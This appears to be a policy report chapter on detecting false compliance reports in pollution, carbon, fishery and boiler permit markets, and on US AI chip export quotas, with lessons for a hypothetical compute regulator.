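The compliance figures from the American, European and Korean markets compare the allowances that firms surrender with the emissions they report. Checking whether those reports are true requires measuring the pollution again. Researchers who did this at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors routinely reported dirty plants as clean. They also tested a different way of hiring and paying auditors, which eliminated most of the false reports.

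### Auditors who worked for the plants

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside audits in 1996 because official inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards, which looked strict on paper, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and let the regulator withdraw a dishonest auditor's licence.

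Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that an auditor with a reputation for leniency would find it easier to win clients. The paper estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

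The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

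### Changing who hires and checks the auditor

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, spent 2009 and 2010 under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
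- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

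| Readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when someone other than the plant had hired them. The new system therefore worked at least partly by giving the same firms less to gain from lying, not only by attracting more honest auditors.

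Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, but capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

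Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution much, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely made serious threats over small violations. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. A compute regulator that used accurate reports to pursue only the most flagrant violations could have the same problem, because small excesses at many firms would still break the cap.

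### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy pay. Every plant under the new system got the same package, and the sample was too small to test each part alone.

Accuracy pay may have made reports more accurate. It began only in the second year, and when it did, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers didn't randomise the timing and something else might have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise repeat check at one of their plants.

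Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. A better-paid auditor could pocket the extra money if nobody checked the work. With repeat checks alone, the auditor would still want the plant to hire it again, and random assignment at the old price wouldn't cover the cost of the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part would have little reason to expect an 80% reduction.

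The engineers who checked the auditors belonged to a separate licensing class that never audited these plants, so they had no clients there to protect. But Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might start to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. The bonus depended on how auditors ranked against each other, so half of them would have received the top rate even if every auditor had lied. Paying it for accuracy within a fixed margin of error would avoid this.

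A compute regulator could charge developers a fee and use the money to hire auditors itself. In Gujarat, the researchers roughly estimated the extra cost at only about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control. But random assignment would be less useful with five developers and three qualified auditors, because the auditors and developers would soon all know each other. An auditor might also be lenient with a developer that could offer it consulting work later, so the regulator would have to ban such contracts for some years after an audit.

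Repeating the measurement would be even harder. The median repeat check in Gujarat came ten days after the auditor's visit, when the plant was usually still making the same things with the same equipment. If Tern, the hypothetical developer, used a thousand GPU-hours in March, an auditor who arrives in December can't measure them again. The second auditor would have to visit during the year or work from records that neither Tern nor the first auditor could change.

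### A market with monitors and deposits

The Gujarat regulator later set up a permit market in the city of Surat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the world's first market for particulate emissions. The experiment covered 318 large plants that burned mostly coal, and all of them had to install continuous particulate monitors. From September 2019, 162 plants chosen at random needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates they emitted, while the other 156 stayed under the old limits on concentration.

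An earlier randomised trial had shown that the monitors alone didn't reduce pollution. Under the old rules, officials could penalise a plant only on the basis of samples they took in person, so a high monitor reading carried no penalty. In the market, monitor readings determined how many permits a plant had to hold. A law that required developers to log their compute but didn't let the regulator use the logs as evidence would probably be just as ineffective.

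Before trading began, each plant had to pay a deposit, 200,000 rupees for most plants. If a plant's permits didn't cover its emissions for a period, the regulator deducted 200 rupees for each uncovered kilogram, and the plant had to refill the deposit. Permits traded at 5 to 16 rupees per kilogram, so falling short cost at least twelve times as much as buying enough permits. The usual deposit covered a shortage of 1,000 kilograms, about what an average plant emitted in a month.

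The regulator enforced the rule from the start. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456, and it hadn't paid its deposit either. The regulator ordered it to close and let it reopen two weeks later, after it paid the deposit and a penalty of 652,000 rupees. Over the ten trading periods, plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market, only 66% of the same plants met the old concentration limits. These are different obligations, but Greenstone and colleagues give a plausible reason for the improvement. The old penalties could be ruinous, but officials imposed them rarely and unpredictably, whereas the new fines were automatic and depended on the size of the permit shortage.

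If a firm can't or won't pay a penalty, the regulator can take the money from the firm's deposit, but only up to the size of the deposit. Tern uses about eight units of compute a month, so at a penalty of $30 a unit, a deposit modelled on Surat's would be roughly $250. That would cover most shortages that Tern reported honestly, but in the earlier example the regulator had to be able to collect $2,000 to deter Tern from hiding 20 units. A deposit meant to deter false reports has to reflect how much the firm could plausibly hide.

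### Permits that expired every month

Plants in Surat couldn't bank permits or borrow from later periods. Each period lasted four to six weeks, and its permits expired after one extra week for final trades. A plant could hold at most 1.5 times its free allocation or 3% of the total cap, whichever was greater.

Europe's first-phase allowances became worthless because there were too many of them and they expired. Surat's regulator avoided this by buying back unused permits at 5 rupees. At the end of each period it also sold unlimited extra permits at 100 rupees, so an honest plant could always buy permits instead of paying the 200-rupee penalty. This limited what a plant could gain by lying in a shortage. But it also allowed emissions to exceed the cap if the permit price reached 100 rupees, which might be acceptable in a quota on electricity use but would be a serious flaw in one on dangerous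 training runs.

A smaller drawback of the buy-back was that a plant that hid 100 kilograms of emissions could sell the 100 unused permits to the regulator for 500 rupees, even if no other plant wanted them. Banning banking therefore shortens the time in which a firm can profit from a false report, but doesn't remove the profit.

Emissions from plants in the market were 20–30% lower than from the others, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. Part of the difference came from the regulator lowering the cap in steps from 280 tons a month to 170. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading cut the plants' running costs for pollution control by 11% at any given level of emissions. The regulator brought the remaining plants into the market in 2022 and opened a second one in Ahmedabad the next year.

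### Can the Surat monitors be trusted?

Surat's rule for missing data resembled the American one. Plants in the market reported more consistently than plants outside it, especially early on. But after a COVID lockdown, the rule attributed high emissions to many plants while they were closed. The regulator gave them extra permits to correct this. Without those permits, 37 plants would have been in violation in that period, and overall compliance would have been 97% instead of 99%.

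Greenstone and colleagues calculate that gaps in the monitoring data would change the result much only if plants in the market emitted far more than the others while their monitors weren't reporting. That is reassuring about missing readings, but it doesn't rule out monitors that worked all day and read 10% too low. A plant in the market saved money whenever its monitor read too low, while a plant under the old system gained almost nothing from a low reading. If plants in the market had tampered with their monitors, the result would have looked like a reduction in pollution.

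Fraud is hard to detect from permit figures alone. In the old Gujarat audits, a cluster of readings just below the limit revealed that auditors were reporting falsely. But in a permit market, honest firms also end up exactly at their limit, because they buy the permits they need and sell the rest. On average, 78% of plants in Surat finished a period with permits that matched their recorded emissions to the kilogram. A compute regulator should expect the same pattern from honest and dishonest developers, so it needs a measurement from another source.

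### Chinese chimneys seen from space

China required coal power plants to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide by July 2014. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from monitors in the plants' chimneys with satellite data. The monitors showed a 13.9% fall in sulphur dioxide concentrations after the deadline. The fall in the satellite data was about half as large on average.

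The plants didn't necessarily invent half of their improvement, because a satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from nearby factories and homes. If a power plant produces half of the sulphur dioxide over an area and accurately reports a 13.9% cut in its own emissions, the total falls by only about 7%.

The regional pattern is more suspicious. Karplus and colleagues found that the two measures agreed less in areas where the limits had tightened more sharply. Plants there had the most to gain from a low reading, so false data would produce this pattern. A larger share of pollution from other sources in those areas would also produce it, and the comparison alone can't prove that any particular plant cheated.

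Even if a second measurement isn't accurate for every firm, it can alert a regulator that something may be wrong, as long as the firms being checked don't control it. Suppose developers' reported compute fell by 10% in the first year of a quota while the electricity supplied to their data centres rose by 5%. More efficient chips couldn't explain this, since they would do more computation with the same power. The developers might have an innocent explanation, such as more power for cooling or a change in the kind of work, but the regulator would know to ask.

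### Forged coal tests

In China's national carbon market, which opened for trading in July 2021, more than 2,000 power companies calculated their emissions from the coal they burned rather than relying on chimney monitors, so a false laboratory report was enough to lower a company's figure. A plant that hadn't tested its coal had to assume a carbon content of 0.03356 tonnes per gigajoule of energy. Ordinary bituminous coal contains about 0.026, so a plant burning it could report emissions more than a fifth lower if it had test results.

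The high default was supposed to encourage testing, much as the American rule encourages plants to keep their meters running. But the first allowances covered emissions in 2019 and 2020. By the time trading began, a plant that had not tested its coal in those years could no longer do so, but it could pay someone to forge the results.

In March 2022, China's environment ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of offences that included falsifying test reports, helping to prepare fake coal samples and approving inaccurate emissions data. The country's carbon market had finished its first compliance period less than three months earlier, and the ministry had announced that companies had surrendered 99.5% of the allowances they owed. But that figure depended on reports of the kind the four firms had helped to produce.

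Some of the forged figures may have been closer to the truth than the official default. That doesn't excuse the forgery, because a laboratory willing to invent a realistic figure can just as easily invent a low one. But a harsh default can backfire when missing records are easy to forge later. The American rule is hard to exploit because a meter records the time of each reading, so a plant can't easily fill a gap a year later, whereas a Chinese plant needed only a backdated document. A compute regulator that charged the maximum for missing logs would therefore have to collect the logs, or at least a tamper-evident copy, as the work was done. The ministry moved in this direction, lowering the default by about 8% in 2022 and later making power companies upload their coal data every month.

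The scandal also shows that false reports can be approved even when plants don't choose their verifiers. Provincial governments organised the verification of carbon reports and could pay the verifiers. But the plants still hired the consultants who prepared their reports and the laboratories that tested their coal. An honest verifier who relied on a forged laboratory report would approve the wrong total. An independent auditor of a developer's compute could make the same mistake if the developer's own contractor set the conversion rates for its chips.

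### China's higher fines

Under the market's original rules, the fine for a false report was between 10,000 and 30,000 yuan. Officials could also deduct the hidden emissions from the firm's next allocation. Suppose a plant hid 100,000 tonnes when allowances cost 50 yuan a tonne, which saved it 5 million yuan. If officials caught the plant, it would lose allowances worth the same amount and pay a fine of at most 30,000 yuan. The false report would be unprofitable only if the chance of detection were over 99%.

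Under Chinese regulations that took effect in May 2024, officials can confiscate the illegal gain and add a fine of five to ten times that amount. If they count the saved allowances as the gain, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter a plant at the lowest fine, and a 9% chance is enough at the highest. Responsible managers face personal fines of up to 200,000 yuan. The regulations also punish laboratories and verifiers that falsify data, and they bar a firm from both preparing and verifying emissions reports in the same province.

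The same regulations raised the penalty for firms that report honestly but don't have enough allowances. The penalty is now five to ten times the market price of each missing allowance, and the firm still has to make up the shortage. Reporting a tonne without an allowance can therefore cost about as much as being caught hiding it, so a firm that can't find allowances for sale has a financial reason to lie.

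The ministry could find out whether the higher fines have reduced fraud by adapting Gujarat's test to coal. It would have part of each sample sealed when the plant collects it, then send a random selection of the sealed samples to laboratories that the plants don't hire.

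## New Zealand fisheries: charges for excess catch and unreported discards

New Zealand has managed commercial fishing through tradable quotas since 1986. Fishers pay a charge on any catch that their quota doesn't cover, but they can hide the excess by throwing it overboard. A high charge encourages this dumping, which officials have to consider when they set it. Since 2023, government cameras on many boats have given some idea of how much crews had been leaving out of their reports.

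### What fishers can catch and save

The government sets a yearly commercial limit for each fish stock, usually one species in one area. Companies own shares of the quota. At the start of the fishing year, each share gives its owner an annual catch entitlement in kilograms, which works like a compute allowance. Fishers can't fully control what they catch, so they can also buy entitlement after they have caught the fish.

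Under the rules in *Regulatory Impact Statement Amendments to the Fisheries Act 1996*, which the Ministry for Primary Industries published in 2025, fishers can carry forward unused catch entitlement, up to 10% of what they held. Someone who held 1,000 kilograms and caught 850 could carry 100 into the next year and would lose the other 50. Fishers can't carry anything forward for a stock whose catch limit the government has just reduced, and some stocks, such as rock lobster, are always excluded.

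A compute regulator worried about saved-up training runs could copy both restrictions, and the 10% limit would also restrict how many allowances a developer could bank by underreporting. Strict limits do have a cost. Rock lobster fishers lost their main export market, China, during the COVID pandemic, and consultants estimated that a one-off 10% carry-forward would have been worth $9.4 million. (All amounts are in New Zealand dollars.)

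### From prosecution to a charge

Fishers who land more than their entitlement covers can sell the extra fish, but they owe the government a "deemed value" for each kilogram, a charge described in Fisheries New Zealand's *Deemed Values Working Group Final Report* (2020). They pay an interim rate each month and get the money back if they find enough entitlement before the year ends. Otherwise they pay a higher annual rate, but they don't have to make up the excess from later entitlement. For many stocks, the rate rises further as the excess grows relative to the fisher's entitlement. Anyone who owes more than $1,000 loses their fishing permit until they pay.

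Until 2001, fishers committed a crime if they caught fish without already holding the right to them, or failed to cover the catch afterwards. They could stay within the law in several ways, including leasing more quota and surrendering the fish to the Crown. This system had become too complex, so the government simplified it by charging for excess catch instead. Fisheries New Zealand credits the change with reducing enforcement costs and making the market for catch entitlement more efficient. A charge also suits accidental catch better, because a fisher can report it without confessing to a crime. Discarding quota fish without permission remained illegal, so fishers paid a charge for excess catch they reported and could be prosecuted for hiding it, broadly in line with the theory of self-reporting.

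### Too low or too high

Suppose entitlement costs $1 a kilogram, the fish sells for $3 a kilogram at the dock, and catching it costs 60 cents a kilogram. A crew has caught a kilogram it has no entitlement for. It has already spent the 60 cents, so only the remaining costs and income matter.

| What the crew does | Deemed value of $2 | Deemed value of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys entitlement and sells the fish | Gains $2 | Gains $2 |
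| Pays the deemed value and sells the fish | Gains $1 | Loses $1 |
| Throws the fish back unreported | Gains nothing, risks a penalty | Gains nothing, risks a penalty |

If there is entitlement for sale, the crew will buy it at either rate. If there is none, a deemed value of $2 gets the fish landed and reported. But the crew could also catch more on purpose, because it would still make 40 cents a kilogram after the cost of catching. At $4, nobody would overfish deliberately, but a crew with accidental catch would save $1 a kilogram by dumping it. To prevent both, the charge has to satisfy:

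landing price − catching cost ≤ deemed value ≤ landing price + qG

Here qG is the expected sanction per kilogram discarded illegally. In this example, a charge between $2.40 and $3 would work even without enforcement.

Such a range is hard to find because real fishers have different costs and prices. The working group noted that line-caught fish landed fresh can sell for two or three times as much as trawled fish landed frozen. If frozen fish sells for $1.50 a kilogram, a $2.50 charge that suits the fresh-fish crew would make the freezer crew lose $1 on every kilogram it landed honestly. In the New Zealand Government's *Changes proposed for deemed value of fish* (2026), fisheries minister Shane Jones proposed separate rates for inshore fish caught by deepwater freezer vessels.

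Deemed values are even harder to set for mixed catches. Suppose a haul includes $1,000 worth of the species the crew wants and 100 kilograms of another that sells for $3 a kilogram. Only a deemed value above $13 a kilogram would make the whole haul unprofitable, but at that level the crew could save more than $10 a kilogram by throwing the unwanted species back. Steeply rising charges also tempt crews to discard fish, so the working group advised officials to consider closer monitoring wherever they use such charges.

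Officials can't tell from the charge's revenue whether they have found the right balance. Fishers paid about $10 million a year between 2001 and 2007, when some were deliberately exceeding their entitlement. A new method of setting rates then cut payments by about half. Fishers may have caught less or dumped more, and either would reduce payments. Fisheries New Zealand acknowledges that heavy discarding could bring a stock's reported landings below the available entitlement even when the true catch exceeds it.

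### Estimates of the hidden catch

Simmons and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstruction of marine fisheries catches for New Zealand (1950-2010)*, tried to estimate the catch missing from the official figures. They began with government catch data, then added unreported landings, discards, and recreational and customary catches. They estimated these additions from stock assessments, academic studies, unpublished reports and accounts from people in the industry.

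The New Zealand Herald reported that their estimate of the total catch was 38.1 million tonnes, 2.7 times the 14 million that New Zealand had reported to the United Nations. For the years after quotas began in 1986, the researchers put the catch at 2.1 times the reported amount. Commercial fishing accounted for most of the difference. In Gulf Journal's *Catch reconstruction* (2016), Simmons called the extent of misreporting to avoid deemed values "a striking finding".

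The estimate doesn't show that deemed values caused most of the misreporting. If the catch was 2.7 times the reported amount over the whole period and 2.1 times after 1986, the ratio must have been above 2.7 before quotas, when there was no deemed value to avoid. Crews also throw back fish that are too small or that nobody will buy.

The fishing industry rejected the study. In Scoop's *Academics’ Report lacks Scientific Credibility* (2016), Tim Pankhurst, head of the industry body Seafood New Zealand, said it relied on "historical anecdotes". The Sustainable Fisheries Partnership's *SFP responds to NZ catch study* argues that old data made current discarding look worse than it was. Another response, in the Herald, was that decades of research showed fish becoming more abundant, but a stock can grow even while fishers underreport their catch. The complaint about anecdotes is more serious.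 Because discards leave few records, researchers have to apply limited evidence to a whole fleet, and one wrong rate could greatly change the total.

The case for closer monitoring also rested on a 2016 ministerial inquiry, which reported evidence of illegal discarding. Fisheries New Zealand (2021) traces the decision to put cameras on boats to that inquiry.

### What crews reported once they had cameras

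Each boat in the camera programme carries two to four government-owned cameras. They send footage to a secure server, where software matches it to the crew's electronic catch reports. Officials check a random selection, weighted towards higher risks, for discrepancies. *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024) compares what boats reported after getting cameras with what the same boats had reported since 2018.

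| What crews reported | Increase with cameras |
|---|---|
| Total discarded fish | 30% |
| Number of species among the discards | 70% |
| Kingfish discarded by trawlers | 9.5 times |
| Snapper discarded by trawlers | 12.8 times |
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times |
| Dolphins caught | 2.5 times |

By April 2024, total reported discards had risen 46%, according to RNZ (2024), the national broadcaster. If crews were throwing back the same amount as before and now reported all of it, they had previously left about a third unreported.

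The increases for individual species look more dramatic partly because crews had reported so little before. Trawlers with cameras reported 2.1 kilograms of discarded snapper per haul, which implies that they had previously reported less than 200 grams. The comparison also has no control group, and the briefing covered only the first six months of the wider rollout, so changes in the season or in fish numbers could explain some of the rise. But crews are unlikely to have changed their fishing this much just as the cameras arrived. Reporting also rose in an earlier trial on longline boats, where Fisheries New Zealand estimated that crews with cameras reported seabird captures at 1.6 to 2.2 times the previous rate.

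These figures are weak evidence about dumping to avoid deemed values. The rules already allowed trawlers to return undersized snapper and, under certain conditions, kingfish, so crews could have reported many of these discards at no cost. A crew that stopped dumping fish illegally would land them instead, and the change would appear in landings and deemed value payments. The cameras do seem to show that crews report poorly when nobody can check, even when they would pay nothing for reporting accurately.

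Cameras changed what fishers reported even though officials didn't watch most of the footage. Officials had reviewed about 2,100 of the first 6,500 fishing events and referred 41 to investigators. In the year to June 2025, they reviewed around 27% of the footage, according to Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras*.

However, Bolger forecast that the programme would cost $15.3 million a year to run for 255 boats, or $60,000 each. The total is about twice what the whole country paid in deemed values in 2017/18. Boats in the category that carries cameras take only about a fifth of New Zealand's total catch. Deepwater vessels take three-quarters, and officials rely more on human observers to monitor the large ones.

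### The fight over discards and footage

Jones's Fisheries Amendment Bill would have used the cameras to relax the discard rules. According to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026), crews could have returned quota fish to the sea if a camera or an observer was monitoring them, but the fish would still have counted against their entitlement. In the earlier example, a crew that threw back a kilogram on camera would have had to buy entitlement for $1 or pay the deemed value, so it would have gained nothing by discarding a fish worth landing.

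That would have charged crews for what they caught instead of what they brought ashore, which removes the main reason to dump fish as long as the cameras work and someone checks the footage. Critics expected more waste. In the Otago Daily Times article *Bill slammed as 'beginning of the end for our fish stocks'*, recreational fisher Matt Watson objected to a related plan to drop minimum sizes for popular commercial species, saying crews would have less reason to avoid young fish. Jones replied that "if you catch them, you pay for them".

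The bill would also have exempted camera footage from freedom-of-information requests, leaving the public with written summaries. Fishing companies said footage could expose workers' private lives and commercial secrets. The Ombudsman, the Law Society and the Privacy Commissioner all thought the existing law gave enough protection. By July 2025, the ministry had received 18 requests for footage and released none to third parties.

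People who leaked footage would have faced fines of up to $50,000, though justice officials had recommended a maximum of $5,000 to $10,000. RNZ's *Fisheries Minister Shane Jones overrode official advice for fines* (2026) quotes Jones as saying he wanted to stop "green vigilantes" from misusing the recordings. A Green MP pointed out that one commercial fisher had been fined just $3,000 for illegal trawling.

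Jones dropped the bill in June 2026 (Pearse, 2026, *Controversial fisheries reforms abandoned, minister cites ‘disharmony’ in Parliament*). In *The Bill is on Ice*, the campaign group LegaSea welcomed the decision because it preserved the size limits and the public's right to request footage, but warned that a later government could revive the plan.

### Hidden fish and hidden compute

Discarded fish are harder to trace than hidden compute. Once a crew throws a fish back, an inspector has little evidence unless a camera recorded it. A developer that runs a secret job still needs chips and electricity, and the chips are usually still there months later. An inspector who finds them can at least estimate how much computing they could have done.

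But the developer has a stronger financial reason to hide its use. A crew that dumps a fish loses the $3 it would have earned from selling it, while a developer that hides a GPU-hour keeps the results of the computation. If the excess charge is $4 a unit and no entitlement or allowances are for sale, an expected sanction of $1 is enough to stop the crew from dumping, but it takes $4 to stop the developer from hiding its use. Hiding compute is more like landing fish secretly or reporting them as another species, because the fisher can still sell them.

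The case for a lenient charge is also weaker for compute. Fishers often exceed their entitlement by accident, whereas a developer short of allowances can usually postpone a training run. Demand for inference is harder to predict, but a company could buy a few spare allowances or limit new sign-ups.

New Zealand's experience with cameras suggests that a compute regulator should install its own logging equipment where it can, even if its staff can check only part of the data. Developers would probably resist for the same reasons as the fishing companies, and because their logs could reveal valuable research. In RNZ's *Olympian Blair Tuke calls on government to scrap Fisheries legislation* (2026), a manager at the seafood company Moana New Zealand opposes public access to footage but is open to letting an independent officer of Parliament review it. A similar officer could inspect developers'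 raw logs and publish only how often their reports were wrong.

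## Quotas on capacity instead of use: Santiago's boilers and US chip exports

New Zealand put cameras on fishing boats to find out what crews really caught. A regulator that can't monitor use so closely could limit equipment instead. Santiago, Chile, took this approach in the 1990s with tradable permits for industrial boilers. In January 2025, the United States announced quotas on the AI chips that most other countries could import.

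### Permits for what a boiler could emit

Chile's government created the Santiago programme by decree in March 1992, and firms had to comply from 1994. It covered about 600 boilers, ovens and large heaters that gave off particulates. Montero, Sanchez and Katz (2002), in *A Market-Based Environmental Policy Experiment in Chile*, explain that continuous meters would have cost too much for sources this small. Instead, the regulator measured each source once a year and calculated the most it could emit:

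emissions capacity = concentration of particulates × maximum flow of exhaust gas

Suppose a boiler's exhaust contains 56 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre and its maximum flow is 5,000 cubic metres an hour. Running day and night, it could emit 6.72 kilograms a day, so its owner needs 6.72 permits, each good for one kilogram a day, even if the boiler runs only in winter. In 1999, the regulated sources ran for 54% of the time on average, so their capacity to emit was well above their actual emissions.

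Existing sources together got free permits for 64% of their original capacity. Owners of new boilers had to buy permits from these sources.

The permits were permanent, which made banking nearly impossible. An owner who shut a boiler down for a year couldn't emit twice as much the next year. Permanent permits for AI chips would have the same advantage, because a developer couldn't save up idle hours for one enormous training run. But permanent permits also made the market sluggish, and Montero and colleagues recommend yearly permits with small auctions. A compute regulator could issue yearly permits and still ban banking.

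### Owners who asked to be regulated

The regulator's initial records, from 1993, left out 85 sources that were already running or started up around that time. Most of their owners later came forward voluntarily, because only existing sources could claim free permits. After several years of reviews, 72 of the 85 received them.

A compute regulator could use the same incentive to find chips, by giving owners free permits for every chip they register before a deadline. Some owners would claim more chips than they have, but an inspector can check these claims by asking to see the chips. In Santiago, only 415 of the 563 existing sources on the original list were eligible, and the rest were duplicates, closed plants or clerical errors.

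Enforcement was weak at first. From 1994 to 1996, the regulator focused on a separate limit on particulate concentration and rarely checked whether owners held enough permits. In 1995, total capacity was 37% higher than the permits allowed, after adjusting for the lighter rules on new sources.

Capacity fell below the cap in 1997 and then dropped sharply, mainly because cheap natural gas became available from Argentina. By July 1999, 178 of the 573 regulated sources were burning it. Montero and colleagues compared the regulated sources with smaller boilers outside the programme and found no statistically clear effect of the permits on whether boilers switched to gas. Santiago therefore shows that a government with few resources can run a capacity quota, but gives little evidence that the quota cut pollution.

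Firms also traded few permits. The regulator had to approve every trade, and by July 1999 it had approved about 160 kilograms a day of trades between regulated sources, only three of them between different firms. A model of a market without such obstacles predicted that more than 1,800 kilograms a day would be traded before the gas arrived. Officials had raised the number of permits that new sources needed and were considering another increase, which probably encouraged firms to keep spare permits, much as Korean firms did with carbon allowances.

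### No reason to run the boiler less

A capacity permit rewards an owner for buying a cleaner or smaller boiler, but not for running it less. Montero (2005), in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*, shows why with a model in which the regulator can see a firm's equipment but not its output. Leaving out the value of any free permits, the firm's profit is:

profit = P × Q − C(Q, x) − R × (1 − x) × M

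Q is the firm's actual output and P is the price of its product. C is the cost of production and pollution control, x is the share of pollution that the equipment removes, and R is the permit price. M is the output that the regulator assumes, such as the most the firm could produce. The last term is the cost of permits. It doesn't contain Q, so producing one more unit requires no extra permits, however high their price. If the regulator could measure output, Q would replace M and each extra unit would cost the firm another R × (1 − x) in permits.

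M doesn't have to be accurate. If the regulator doubles it for everyone, firms need twice as many permits, and the regulator can issue twice as many. Problems arise when firms use different shares of their capacity. Suppose each of two boilers could emit 10 kilograms a day, but one runs 90% of the time and the other 20%, so they actually emit 11 kilograms between them. The regulator wants to halve their combined capacity.

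| How the owners halve capacity | Capacity afterwards | Actual emissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each boiler becomes half as dirty | 10 kg | 5.5 kg |
| The busy boiler becomes completely clean | 10 kg | 2 kg |
| The seldom-used boiler becomes completely clean | 10 kg | 9 kg |

A fixed standard for all boilers produces the first result, while trading produces the second or third, depending on which boiler is cheaper to clean. Permits therefore work best when the busiest firms can cut pollution most cheaply. They can lead to more pollution than a standard when cutting pollution is expensive for the busiest firms, or when cleaner equipment costs more to run and production shifts to dirtier firms.

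Even then, permits may be better. In Montero's model they never cost firms more than the best fixed standard, and the saving grows as firms' costs differ more. In one numerical example, permits bring 33% more net benefit than a standard. In another, they bring 8% less, and combining permits with a minimum standard does better than either alone. Santiago combined the two, because every source also had to meet the concentration limit.

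Trading could increase the total use of AI chips without adding any chips. Suppose Tern has 100 chips that are busy 90% of the time, while a rival has 100 that are busy 30% of the time. On average, 120 chips are working. The rival sells 50 chips and their permits to Tern and does all its own work on the other 50. If Tern keeps its new chips as busy as its old ones, an average of 165 chips will be working, an increase of more than a third. A regulator that needs a firm limit on use would have to assume that all 200 chips run all the time.

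### Counting chips by their performance

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the US quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule, released on 13 January 2025. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the rule as a way to keep powerful AI from hostile countries while ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Eighteen allies could expect approval, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal, and every other country had a quota.

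BIS counted chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because each operation is a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the licence requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that also met a second performance threshold.

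TPP measures a chip's peak speed at arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but can move data to and from memory about 40% faster, which makes it better at many AI tasks. Under a quota in TPP, buyers would prefer the H200, and actual computing power would grow without using more of the quota.

The full text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets each quota country's allocation at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is:

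790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as much. The 50,000 was a total for all three years. BIS would count only the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025 and refuse further applications once they reached the limit. Each application needed a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the order covered, so a company would have found it hard to reserve a country's whole allocation to keep rivals out.

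### Separate ceilings for companies

A data-centre company that passed a security review could get its own ceiling on chips in each country, and that ceiling rose every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips under the company's ceiling didn't count towards the country's allocation.

| Date | Company's ceiling in one country | Approximate number of H100s |
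|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,582.5 million TPP | 100,000 |
| End of 2026 | 4,272.75 million TPP | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

The ceiling applied to all the chips a company had installed under the rule, so a company that installed none in 2025 could still install 120,000 in the first quarter of 2026. This resembles unlimited banking, except that the company saved permission to install chips rather than hours of computing.

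Large companies from the United States and its allies could instead apply for a worldwide authorisation. Under it, they could put no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

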